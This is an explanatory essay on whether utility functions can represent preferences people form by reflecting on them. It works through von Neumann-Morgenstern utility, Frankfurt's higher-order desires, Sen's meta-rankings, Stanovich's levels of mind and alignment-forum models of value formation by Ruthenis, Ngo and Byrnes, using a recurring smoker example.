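# Can a utility function capture human preferences that people form by reflecting on them?

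## Preferences, utility functions and thinking about one's own preferences

A smoker prefers smoking tonight to not smoking, but she would also prefer not to have the craving. Economists and decision theorists usually describe what people want with a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Philosophers and psychologists have paid more attention to how people judge their wants, argue with themselves about them, and sometimes end up wanting something else. Do people need a capacity to monitor and evaluate their own thinking in order to form their preferences? If they do, can a utility function include that capacity, and would including it explain anything?

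The answers matter in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because many proposals give an AI a utility function meant to represent human values. An AI working for the smoker would have to choose between bringing her cigarettes and helping her stop wanting them.

### The basic terms

A preference is a ranking of one option above another by a person or other agent. A smoker can feel drawn to both cigarettes and healthy lungs, but she has a preference only once she ranks one above the other. A higher-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. Her desire to smoke and her desire to lose that desire are logically consistent because the first is about smoking and the second is about craving, but they can still favour different choices when a friend offers her a cigarette.

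Every utility function has a domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes and argues against a common view in which the domain is the set of possible physical configurations of the universe and the function gives each one a real number. Working economists use much smaller domains. A study of tobacco sales might need only packs bought per week and money left over, a domain that can't represent a smoker's regret. Others want a domain larger than the set of physical configurations. A commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post about the role of utility functions in AI safety, argues that human values concern entire histories of the world, because people would prevent past suffering if they could. If the histories also include the agent's thoughts, a function can give a smoke-free evening full of craving a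 lower number than one without craving.

A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation. The smoker's policy covers the party where everyone smokes, the morning after, and many situations she will never face. Two people with the same policy would act the same way in every situation, whatever they think or feel.

Deliberation is thinking that can change what a person prefers or chooses before they act. Metacognition is monitoring, evaluating or controlling one's own thinking. A smoker deliberates when she compares the price of a pack with the pleasure it will give her, which does not require metacognition. If she notices that the thought "one won't hurt" comes to her only after two drinks, and decides to distrust it, she is thinking about her own thinking. A metacognitive architecture is an organisation of the mind in which a distinct process represents and regulates the processes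 that produce choices. The smoker's distrust of her excuse is evidence of metacognition, but much weaker evidence of a distinct process, because the same process she uses to evaluate cigarettes might also evaluate her excuses.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best-known reason for thinking that a utility function can represent someone's preferences is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. The modern version has four axioms:

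- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the person prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
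- Independence: she prefers A to B exactly when she prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C and any p above zero.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy such axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. For a lottery that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

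p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit. Multiplying every value of u by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every value, does not change the ranking of lotteries.

Suppose the smoker can have a cigarette, nicotine gum or nothing tonight, and prefers them in that order. Let u(cigarette) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0. By continuity, there is a gamble between a cigarette and nothing that she likes exactly as much as the gum. If that gamble gives her a 40% chance of the cigarette, then u(gum) = 0.4. She must be indifferent between the gum and the gamble before anyone can assign this number, and it would be 0.4 whether her indifference came from a month of soul-searching, an advertisement or withdrawal.

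So the theorem gives a representation of preferences but doesn't explain how they arise. It also doesn't show that real people satisfy the axioms, which is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence. A commenter under *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post about the evolution of moral intuitions, made this point against a defender of standard economics. The commenter argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove, or try to prove, that people maximise anything. They took this assumption from the older study of gambling, where people do plausibly try to maximise money.

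The theorem also needs probabilities as an input. One commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* notes that it starts from lotteries whose probabilities everyone already knows, while other results derive an agent's probabilities from consistency requirements. Another commenter thinks this difference is small, since a few well-understood sources of chance, such as fair coins, are enough to calibrate the agent's other probabilities. Suppose the smoker prefers a cigarette to gum, and is indifferent between a 60% chance of the cigarette (with gum otherwise) and "a cigarette if the shop is open, gum if it is shut". Then she gives the shop a 60% probability of being open. This method infers her beliefs from her preferences, so it also requires her to have those preferences already.

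Wanting not to want a cigarette violates none of the four axioms. But before a smoker has thought the matter through, she may have no ranking at all between a longer life without cigarettes and a somewhat shorter one with them, which violates completeness. Her ranking at breakfast may also differ from her ranking at midnight. The theorem applies to one ranking at a time, so it would yield a separate utility function for each, without explaining how she gets from one to the other or which deserves more weight.

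### What "captured" can mean

People who disagree about whether a utility function captures human preferences are often making different claims. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates several of them. One is that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences for research. Another is that a given person's values would converge on some utility function with enough time and resources to reflect. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. In the smoker's case, it helps to distinguish prediction, explanation and guidance.

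A function captures her preferences in the predictive sense if an observer can use it to forecast her choices. An economist with a crude function over packs and money can easily predict that she will buy fewer packs when the price goes up, without considering her regrets.

Explanation is harder, because different accounts of a person can yield the same forecasts. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* gives the example of parents who make sacrifices for their children. One theory includes the children's welfare in the parents' utility function. Another includes only the parents' own welfare, but adds that natural selection gave parents ways of deciding that favour their children. The post treats the two theories as observationally equivalent. Similarly, if a smoker's record shows that she turns down cigarettes, she may value her health more than the cigarettes, or she may value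 the cigarettes more but be keeping to a rule she made last month.

The third sense concerns what the smoker, her doctor or an AI should promote. A function fitted to her purchases gives cigarettes a high number, and an assistant that maximised it would keep her supplied with them. A function fitted to what she would endorse on reflection might give them a low number, but it would predict her purchases poorly. Evidence that people choose inconsistently is therefore a weaker objection to using utility functions for guidance than to using them for prediction. One commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* defends them on this ground, calling utility theory a theory of what people can coherently value on reflection. The commenter also suggests that little is lost by smoothing out inconsistent preferences, since nobody could fully satisfy them anyway.

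That last step is doubtful. Another participant in the discussion loves their children and likes chocolate, but observes that the liking for chocolate is steadier from moment to moment, because children are sometimes infuriating. An AI should still put the children first. Similarly, if the smoker's craving returns every evening while her resolve comes and goes, a procedure that looked for her most consistent preference would find the craving.

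### What "requires" can mean

The claim that human preferences require a metacognitive architecture is ambiguous too, and the versions call for different evidence.

On a constitutive reading, preferences consist partly in self-evaluation, so the smoker's urge would not count as her preference until she had in some way accepted it. This cannot be true of all preferences if a preference is any ranking of one option above another, since an animal that reliably takes one food over another has a ranking without evaluating itself. A defender of the constitutive reading therefore has to limit it to a narrower class, such as the preferences a person endorses, and explain why that class is the one that matters.

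On a causal reading, self-evaluation helps to produce people's preferences. If the smoker had never examined her habit, she would rank cigarettes higher than she does. Psychologists can test this directly by prompting or hindering reflection and seeing whether people's rankings change. The causal claim may well be true of only some preferences. Few people, for example, have had to examine themselves to prefer a warm room to a freezing one.

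On another, developmental reading, people need self-evaluation to acquire certain preferences but can keep them without it. The smoker might spend a year arguing herself out of cigarettes and afterwards refuse them without a thought. A psychologist who studied her as she refused one would find no self-evaluation, but the developmental claim could still be right.

These differences affect what a utility function has to contain. If self-evaluation only affects how preferences develop, a function can leave it out and still represent the former smoker's settled ranking correctly. But if some preferences consist partly in self-evaluation, a function whose domain omits it can't fully represent them.

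### Sotala's objection

*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (Sotala, 2010), a short piece on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, already contains much of the dispute. It questions the forum's habit of talking as if individual people had utility functions. Sotala grants that an enormously complicated function could in principle model a person's preferences, but notes that there are endless other ways to model them and asks which is the most useful and which brings in the fewest misleading intuitive assumptions. Sotala considers utility functions a good tool for designing an AI, because designers want its preferences to be stable, predictable and protected against Dutch books (sets of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss), whereas human preferences fit these requirements poorly.

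In support, Sotala quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who in 1995 made three complaints about classical utility theory and nearly all of its modified descendants:

- They contain no account of the underlying motives that give an outcome its utility at a given time. A function can assign a number to the smoker's next cigarette, but the withdrawal that pushes the number up is no part of the theory.
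- They treat utilities as static, and have no good account of how and why values change or why preferences are so often inconsistent. The smoker's breakfast and midnight rankings are a case in point.
- They offer no serious account of deliberation, with its wavering and distress, and are silent on the known relationships between how long people deliberate and what they choose.

Van Gelder noticed that all three involve time, and suspected that the whole approach of treating decisions as expected utility calculations was flawed. Sotala offered decision field theory as a model closer to how people decide. In this model, a person's attention moves between possible consequences until one option gathers enough weight.

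The complaints are strongest against utility functions as explanations. In the gum example, the 0.4 does not record any motive, change or deliberation. The complaints are less decisive against prediction. One reader replied to Sotala that microeconomics forecasts the response to prices quite well from a very simple model of rationality, and another objected that such forecasts are trivial and offer little insight into individual human behaviour. Sotala conceded that a utility function can be a useful model of people in some situations, as long as it is remembered to be a simplification. As for guidance, a commenter asked whether Sotala was criticising the modelling of human behaviour or of human values. The distinction matters because a function that describes what would be good for the smoker does not have to reproduce her wavering. Sotala also allows that it may be meaningful to speak of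 a utility function as the outcome people would reach without their limits of attention and computation.

A defender of utility functions can also answer van Gelder more directly, by pointing out that a utility function doesn't have to be a short formula or use a fixed list of goods. Its domain can include the hour, the nicotine in the smoker's blood and every thought she has on the way to a decision. In the extreme case, as another commenter pointed out, it can assign 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The relocation objection is that encoding deliberation in a utility function moves the unexplained part without explaining it. The smoker's second thoughts are now in the function or its domain, but how they lead her to prefer quitting is no clearer than before.

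## The case that human preferences depend on self-evaluation

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Many animals have desires, but as far as he could tell, only humans also want to have or be rid of particular desires. A few years later the economist Amartya Sen made a related point in criticizing his own profession, and the psychologist Keith Stanovich has since proposed a mechanism for this kind of self-criticism. Writers on AI alignment have added models in which an agent arrives at its values by examining itself. These arguments make it plausible that self-evaluation shapes much of what people prefer, but they give less support to the claim that people could not form preferences without it.

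### Frankfurt's wanton

Sider, in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, sets out Frankfurt's terms:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do a certain thing, such as smoke.
- A person's will is the desire that succeeds in producing action. If the smoker lights up, her will was to smoke, however much she also wanted to refrain.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire.
- A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

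Someone can have a second-order desire without the matching volition. *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. The psychologist might want to feel their craving, to understand it, without wanting to end up taking drugs.

Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton can have conflicting desires and can reason well about how to satisfy them, but doesn't care which of them it acts on. Frankfurt compared an unwilling addict with a wanton one. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he has rejected. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires about taking the drug, but he doesn't care which one prevails.

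The two addicts could take the same drug at the same hour every day. A utility function defined only over their actions would treat them alike, even though one would welcome a cure and the other would be indifferent to it. This is a good reason for a description of human preferences to include people's attitudes to their own desires.

This is not yet a reason to think that preferences depend on such attitudes, since the wanton also prefers the drug to abstaining. Frankfurt's argument concerns only the desires that are truly a person's own. On his developed view, as Sayre-McCord and Smith summarise it in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, a desire is a person's own if she wants it to lead all the way to action and has no still higher-order aversion to wanting this. Gary Watson objected that a higher-order desire lacks the authority to make another desire her own unless the higher-order desire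 reflects what she values.

Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that ownership requires approval. They describe an alcoholic who sincerely wants her desire to get drunk to have no effect on what she does. The desire may still be central to who she is, and disowning it would be disingenuous. They suggest that an attitude belongs to a person if it is stable, meaning that it survives experience, new information and reflection. By that standard, the smoker's craving may be hers even though she has never approved of it. They allow that Frankfurt may instead have captured which desires a person willingly owns. So even within the narrower class, self-evaluation is essential only if "one's own" means "endorsed".

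### Sen's rankings of rankings

Sen was concerned with whole orderings of options, where Frankfurt had considered single desires. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticised the method of revealed preference. An economist using this method sees someone choose x and reject y, infers that the person prefers x, and then defines utility as a number that represents this preference. Anyone who chooses consistently maximises utility in this sense, whether egoist or altruist. Sen complained that the theory uses preferences to explain behaviour but defines those preferences only by behaviour.

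He thought the theory had content, because it requires people's choices to be consistent and they might not be. But he pointed out that this is hard to test. If a smoker buys a pack in January and refuses one in March, an economist can call her inconsistent or conclude that her tastes have changed. Her purchases alone can't show which is right, but a record of her thinking in February might.

Sen also objected that economists use a single preference ordering for too many purposes. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he writes that the ordering is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually does. A person with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". The smoker has a use for them, since the ordering that describes what she does in the evenings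 differs from the one she would give her doctor as a summary of what she should do.

Sen's remedy was to let people rank the preference orderings they could have. A meta-ranking of this kind would rank the six strict orderings of a cigarette, nicotine gum and nothing. The smoker might place "nothing, then gum, then cigarette" at the top and her current "cigarette, then gum, then nothing" at the bottom. A meta-ranking contains more information than a wish to stop craving cigarettes because it also covers the orderings in between. If she ranks "gum, then cigarette, then nothing" above her current ordering, then learning to prefer gum to cigarettes would count as progress even if she never came to rank "nothing" first.

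Such a ranking can affect behaviour without changing a person's tastes. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives the example of someone who wishes they liked vegetarian food more. They may order the vegetarian dish because they prefer a world in which they make that choice, even though they still like lamb better. Someone watching the meal can't tell whether they ordered the dish for this reason or because they like it more.

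A defender of a single utility function could reply that the diner values acting on principle as well as eating lamb, and that one ordering over suitably described meals covers both. Richard Jeffrey had already worked out a formal treatment of higher-order preference. The reply weakens Sen's claim that one ordering is not enough, but a defender who makes it still accepts Sen's observation that the diner's choice depends on an opinion about their own tastes.

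### Stanovich's three levels of mind

Frankfurt and Sen describe the results of self-evaluation, and Stanovich tries to explain the mental processes that produce them. He starts by distinguishing two types of processing. According to Evans and Stanovich (2013), Type 1 processes are rapid and autonomous, and supply a default response unless Type 2 processes intervene. Type 2 processes support hypothetical thinking and rely heavily on working memory. Type 1 processes move the smoker's hand to the pack as she sits down with a coffee, and Type 2 processes let her picture tomorrow's cough.

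Stanovich, in *Rationality and the reflective mind*, divides Type 2 processing again, which gives three levels:

- The autonomous mind carries out Type 1 processing.
- The algorithmic mind sustains "decoupled" representations, which a person holds apart from her picture of how things are so that she can run a simulation. The smoker can imagine being indifferent to cigarettes without mistaking this for her actual state.
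- The reflective mind detects when autonomous processing needs interrupting. It is also home to thinking dispositions. *Review of Rationality and the Reflective Mind* mentions the tendency to collect information before making up one's mind and the tendency to seek out different viewpoints.

For the smoker, the sequence might begin when coffee triggers the urge and the reflective mind interrupts before she lights the cigarette. The algorithmic mind then represents two versions of her, one who wants cigarettes and one who doesn't, and she finds that she would rather be the second. She now has a second-order preference, which can compete with the urge in controlling what she does.

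Evaluating one's own preferences takes both an ability and a motive, and Stanovich's *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) treats them as separable. Decoupling lets people represent a preference they don't have. They also need a motive to criticise the preferences they do have, which Stanovich credits the philosopher David Velleman with identifying. Without it, a clever smoker with a vivid imagination might never question her habit. The goal of this criticism is what Robert Nozick called rational integration, or consistency between first-order and second-order preferences.

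Integration can go either way, as a passage from Stanovich's book shows. *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces it on an online forum (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the values people would reach on reflection). John smokes. Write S for smoking, ∼S for not smoking, and ≻ for "preferred to". John's first two levels conflict:

First order: S ≻ ∼S

Second order: (∼S ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ ∼S)

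He can then ask which of these matters more to him. If he ratifies the second-order preference, his third-order judgement is

[(∼S ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ ∼S)] ≻ [S ≻ ∼S].

Stanovich expects this to add to the pressure on John to join a programme for quitting, see his doctor and stay out of smoky bars. But if John prefers smoking more strongly than he prefers to be someone who doesn't want to smoke, he will probably take none of these steps. His wish to be different may then fade until all three levels favour smoking and he is fully integrated.

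For this reason Stanovich does not treat the highest level as the true self. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who repair a boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others, and warns that the plank they stand on may be rotten. Similarly, a person's higher-order judgements can come from ideas that harm them. He also thinks people can realistically manage about three levels at most outside social matters.

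One reader of the passage asked how to tell a real second-order preference from a mistaken belief about oneself. John may think it is good to believe that smoking is bad, and report this as a wish not to want cigarettes. Stanovich's account suggests a partial test. A second-order preference is supposed to compete for control of behaviour, so it should sometimes make John give something up, such as an evening at his usual bar. If it never does, his report is weak evidence that he has the preference.

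It is also unclear how separate the levels are, which is a serious gap in the case that humans have a metacognitive architecture. According to the review, Stanovich seems to assign a function to the algorithmic mind if IQ tests measure it, and to the reflective mind if tests of rational and critical thinking do. Differences between these scores can show that some intelligent people rarely question themselves, but they can't by themselves show that each person has separate processes for simulating and regulating.

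### Why simpler animals might be more consistent

Many experiments show that people violate the axioms of rational choice, while studies suggest that other animals largely satisfy them. Stanovich proposed in 2013 that this difference arises because the axioms are easier for a simpler mind to follow, and gave three reasons.

- Contextual complexity: people respond to more features of a situation than the experimenter's description of the options includes. A smoker may accept a cigarette from a friend and refuse the same cigarette when her daughter is in the room. If an economist records both options as "one cigarette", she looks inconsistent.
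- Symbolic complexity: an act can matter for what it stands for. Refusing one cigarette does almost nothing for her lungs, but it may mean to her that she is no longer a smoker.
- The strong evaluator's struggle: people who judge their own desires try to bring them into line, and the attempt can unsettle the desires. Stanovich thinks this makes first-order preferences more sensitive to context, and so more likely to violate the axioms.

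Only the last of these is about self-evaluation. Stanovich noted that it has a testable consequence: if consistency is all that counts, people led to rely on Type 1 processing alone might do better than people who mix Type 1 and Type 2 processing.

Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, describes an experiment that seems to support the comparison. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People usually reject low offers as unfair. When Jensen, Call and Tomasello adapted the game for chimpanzees in 2007, the proposers almost always made selfish offers and the responders accepted nearly anything above zero.

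The chimpanzees maximised what they received, but the humans didn't necessarily violate an axiom. A person can consistently prefer nothing for either player to one coin for themselves and nine for the other. As Sen noted, consistent altruists also count as utility maximisers. The game shows that people care about more than the reward, which fits Stanovich's point about context, but it doesn't test the strong evaluator's struggle.

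Zilhão objects to how the argument infers a cause. Following the biologist Alex Kacelnik, he separates psychological rationality (having an articulated network of beliefs and desires), economic rationality (choosing consistently, as if maximising expected utility) and biological rationality (maximising fitness). On his reading, Stanovich infers the cause from a difference between humans and simple animals. Natural selection makes both biologically rational, but economic rationality follows only in simple animals. Since humans have complex minds, Stanovich concludes that this complexity must have broken the link between biological and economic rationality.

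This works only if animals are normally economically rational, and Zilhão argues that they aren't. Researchers have conclusively observed animals with inconsistent preference rankings, and have suggested plausible ways these rankings could serve the animals' fitness. They can often restore consistency by redescribing the options or changing the utility function, but they can do the same for humans. Doing so systematically makes the account look ad hoc and risks making it trivial. Zentall's *What Suboptimal Choice Tells Us About the Control of Behavior* documents other lapses, including animals that persist with a losing project because of what they have already put into it and animals that gamble at a loss. These lapses count for less against Stanovich, since an animal could gamble badly every time and still have consistent preferences.

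If Zilhão is right, the contrast between people and animals is too weak to support a theory of human self-evaluation. If Stanovich is right, bees have rankings stable enough to satisfy the axioms without critiquing their desires. That would be evidence that self-evaluation disturbs human preferences, and so has a causal role in them, but it would count against the idea that a creature needs self-evaluation to have preferences at all.

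### Two models from AI alignment

Stanovich's smoker criticises preferences she already has. Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* more ambitiously tries to explain how an agent, human or artificial, could form explicit values from something that isn't yet a set of values.

The agent starts with a collection of heuristics, simple rules that prompt an action in response to some feature of the world. A selection process, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, built them in because they tended to work. When two heuristics conflict, their relative strengths determine what the agent does. One of the smoker's heuristics might prompt her to reach for a cigarette when she is tense, and another might prompt her to slow down when she is short of breath. The agent also has a model of the world and later gains a general-purpose search procedure, which takes a target and finds the actions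 that would bring the modelled world closest to it.

The search procedure has no direct access to what the heuristics are for, so the agent has to study them much as an outsider would. It gathers statistics on when each one fires and which ones fire together. It also imagines situations it has never met and checks what the heuristics would recommend there. From all this it infers a goal for each heuristic, and then it combines the goals, a step Ruthenis calls value compilation:

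- If two goals both serve some further goal, the agent adopts the further goal and drops the original two. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows and concludes that what he values is high status. He would now happily exchange them for yachts and champagne.
- If the agent finds no further goal, it keeps both and trades them off according to the strengths of the underlying heuristics.
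- If one goal always defeats another, the agent can take a compiled goal apart and try again. Ruthenis's example is a desire to smoke that conflicts with a concern for health. If the desire came from wanting a way to relax and wanting to feel cool, a "fabulous fidget toy" might satisfy both.

The result is a single explicit goal or a short list of abstract ones, which Ruthenis treats as the agent's utility function. This result depends on the order of events. Someone who spends years reading about spiders in a country with few of them may decide that she likes spiders, then move abroad and discover that they frighten her. She may settle on liking them from a distance. If she had felt the fear from the start, she might only have found them neat.

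Self-examination can also distort the values people arrive at. Some heuristics affect the compilation process, for example by blocking any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends, and Ruthenis expects these to gain more influence than the rest. People also take shortcuts, such as adopting a religion or philosophy that is supposed to provide the answer, so their final values may have little to do with the heuristics they began with.

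Ruthenis calls this a toy model and supports it with arguments, not experiments. The main argument is that an agent with scattered goals would be open to Dutch books, slow to decide and lost in unfamiliar situations, so it has reason to unify them. A commenter who admired the post strongly disagreed with this step, denying that the theorems about coherent choice imply it. The commenter saw utility more as a way to measure particular trade-offs, such as ice cream against diamonds, than as something an agent pursues everywhere. The commenter also doubted that most human caring works by internalising a system of norms. If that is right, Ruthenis may have described philosophical reflection better than how most people form their preferences.

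Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* starts with an agent that already has values, meaning concepts it considers desirable in themselves. The agent learns to represent them as special cases of simpler and broader values. Ngo compares this to physicists coming to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Unlike a new physical theory, which has to fit the data, a new value has to preserve enough of what the agent cared about before.

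Ngo therefore describes the process as a balance between two "meta-values": simplicity, a preference for a few broad principles, and conservatism, a preference for keeping existing values and goals. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about total welfare, and they accept some conclusions that most people reject. For this reason, Ngo thinks utilitarianism attracts people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism. A less drastic example is someone who turns many separate worries about harm to nature into an identity as an environmentalist.

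Suppose the smoker wears a seat belt, avoids drunk drivers and gets her moles checked. She might come to see all of these as ways of looking after her body. Simplicity would then count against the evening cigarette, the one habit that doesn't fit, and conservatism would count in favour of keeping it. Ngo gives no measure of either meta-value and treats finding one as an open problem, so we can't yet use the account to predict what she will do. Ngo thinks people have a strong drive to systematise their morality and a weak one elsewhere, and notes that they rarely feel the urge to systematise their taste in food. On this account, such revisions should therefore be more common in morality. Values can also narrow, as when someone who cared about friendship in general comes to care mainly about a few particular friends.

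### From "people reflect" to "people must reflect"

A person must have a preference before evaluating it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug before he can object to the craving, and Sen's diner likes lamb before wishing otherwise. In Stanovich's account, reflection interrupts a response that autonomous processing has already produced. Ruthenis's agent acts on its heuristics, and does much better than chance, before it can study them. So these arguments cannot show that every preference depends on self-evaluation. If every preference did, the smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes would also need evaluating, as would her verdict on that wish, and so on without end.

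A more modest claim is that some preferences depend on self-evaluation. Adults often feel alienated from their own choices, and sometimes act on principle against their tastes. This shows that they evaluate themselves and that doing so can affect what they do, but not that they had no other way to reach the same preferences. A smoker who turned against cigarettes after months of self-criticism might have turned against them just as firmly after a frightening X-ray.

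Preferences about one's own desires require self-evaluation by definition. The smoker can't want to be free of her craving unless she can represent the craving and evaluate it. Such preferences are probably more common than they sound, because many things people care about involve their own motives, such as being generous for the right reasons or no longer resenting a sister. But this shows only that people with such preferences can think about their desires, not that they use a distinct process to do so.

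Showing that the broad values in Ruthenis's and Ngo's models require self-examination is harder, because it means ruling out every unreflective way of producing them, and both writers describe a possible one. Ngo suggests that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training, could systematise a model's values without the model reasoning about them. Ruthenis considers the bacterium *E. coli*, which cannot examine itself. A scientist could list its built-in responses, map its environment and compile a set of values for it. Ruthenis is unsure how meaningful it is to call these the bacterium's values, but the example distinguishes what a utility function contains from who worked it out.

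Evidence about humans would have to come from people who can't evaluate their desires, or can't yet, but who otherwise learn normally. Frankfurt counts babies as wantons, and one reader of the Stanovich passage asked when children first develop wants about their wants. If certain preferences never appeared before that age, that would support the developmental claim. Psychologists would still have to separate the effect of self-evaluation from that of language, which children acquire in the same years and which gives them new things to want.

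## The case that ordinary valuation is enough

People may evaluate their own desires by the same process they use to evaluate cigarettes and sandwiches. On this view, a preference about preferences is an ordinary preference about oneself. A smoker can dislike her craving much as she dislikes the smell of an ashtray, provided that her mental model of herself includes the craving. Her higher-order preference would still be real, but she would not need a separate reflective level of the kind Stanovich describes to form it.

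### One signal for every thought

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who studies how brains produce motivation, has developed this view in detail. He proposes that one part of the brain generates thoughts, which include plans, memories, perceptions and imagined futures. Another part gives each thought a valence, a number for how good or bad it seems. A thought tends to stay in mind if its valence is positive and is soon replaced by another if its valence is negative. If a thought with positive valence is a plan to do something now, the person will probably do it. For example, if someone in bed thinks of getting up, the valence of that thought determines whether they get up or go back to thinking about staying there.

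Byrnes traces all valence to innate drives, which are genetically specified circuits that respond to things like pain, food and other people's feelings. Learning then spreads valence from one thought to another. If thinking about clearing an inbox keeps reminding someone of one annoying email, the inbox becomes unpleasant to think about too.

On Byrnes's account, then, the brain does contain an evaluator, the part that assigns valence, and it evaluates thoughts about oneself in the same way as all other thoughts. *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024) distinguishes thinking about a tricky maths problem from thinking about oneself doing the problem. Byrnes calls the second thought self-reflective, and it has its own valence, which may be positive even if the problem is tedious.

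Byrnes applies the account to a smoker who wants to quit:

1. The idea of smoking now has positive valence because she expects it to feel good.
2. The idea of quitting also has positive valence.
3. She notices that her urge to smoke keeps getting in the way of quitting, so the idea of having the urge acquires negative valence.
4. She now wants to smoke and also wants not to want to.

Whether she smokes depends on where her attention goes, which may change within an evening. As a simplification, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as roughly a weighted average over its parts. Suppose the relief of a cigarette is worth +6 and the picture of herself as someone who can't quit is worth −7. If relief takes up 80% of her attention, the thought of smoking has a valence of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−7) = 3.4, and she smokes. If relief takes up only 30%, the valence is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−7) = −3.1, and she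 doesn't.

The smoker may still feel that she stands above the craving and judges it. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, Byrnes argues that people see a motivation as their own "desire" when the self-reflective thought of it has positive valence, and otherwise as an "urge" from outside. In his view, the inner agent that seems to do the wanting doesn't correspond to anything real. If so, the smoker's sense of being a judge is weak evidence that her brain contains a judge.

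The account also explains why people can sincerely announce plans they don't carry out. Saying "I'm going to quit" is itself an action. When the smoker says it, she is thinking about how she will come across, and the discomfort of quitting seems vague and far off. Her disapproval of smoking therefore influences what she says more than what she does when a friend offers her a cigarette.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers provides some academic support. He writes in *On Valence* that researchers increasingly regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decision making in humans and other animals. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he adds that the valence of a desire enters directly into decisions, whereas the urge to move matters only indirectly, because holding it back takes effort and so feels unpleasant. But the common-currency claim covers only intuitive choices, and the smoker may spend an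 hour arguing with herself in words. Byrnes answers that careful thought is a series of further thoughts, each with its own snap valence. This proposal is coherent, but the evidence about intuitive choice doesn't establish it.

### Why people disapprove of their own desires

The smoker came to disapprove of her urge because it got in the way of something else she wanted. Byrnes has since put more weight on a social source of such disapproval. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) starts from an agent that cares only about things in the outside world. For such an agent, the main effect of wanting something is getting it, so if getting it is good, wanting it is good too. The agent's preferences about its desires therefore match those desires.

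Byrnes argues that humans differ because of an innate drive called Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when someone they admire seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. Imagining the reaction triggers a weaker version of the same reward, so the smoker can feel bad about her craving when she is alone if she pictures her daughter's face.

Byrnes gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If their friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, the person will probably think they really want to walk and complain of being addicted to a book. If their friends were bookish, the person would instead blame restlessness for keeping them from reading. They could enjoy each activity just as much in both cases.

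Byrnes's account of Approval Reward complicates the claim that one process is enough. He grants that the common belief that desires and urges have different sources has a "kernel of truth", since Approval Reward produces most of the desires people endorse and other drives produce most of their urges. Approval Reward also responds to what people are thinking and changes what they do later, which comes close to monitoring and control. But it reacts to the approval a smoker imagines, and it could do this without representing how her craving leads her to smoke, so it falls short of a metacognitive architecture. Byrnes also places the underlying circuit in cell groups of the hypothalamus that are still hypothetical.

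A smoker who wanted healthy lungs but didn't care what anyone thought of her would still have a reason to dislike her craving, because it would be an obstacle to her goal, but she would not feel the extra shame that comes from Approval Reward.

### How much of the work valence does

Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, gives language a larger role, proposing that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language and are only loosely tied to innate drives. On this view, a smoker could come to see smoking as a weakness through years of conversation, even if she had enjoyed every cigarette. Byrnes would agree that she learned this from other people but would say it motivates her because of her social drives.

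Millidge also proposes that the prefrontal cortex acts as a kind of controller, which learns by reinforcement how to steer the rest of the cortex through a long train of thought. Millidge compares it to a program that learns which prompts will get a language model to solve a problem too long for one prompt. The prefrontal cortex can also override habits, as in the Stroop task, where someone might have to say "blue" when the word "red" is printed in blue ink. It learns partly from the same dopamine signals that train habits, so the brain might have a separate process for control without a separate source of values. Millidge describes much of the proposal as highly speculative.

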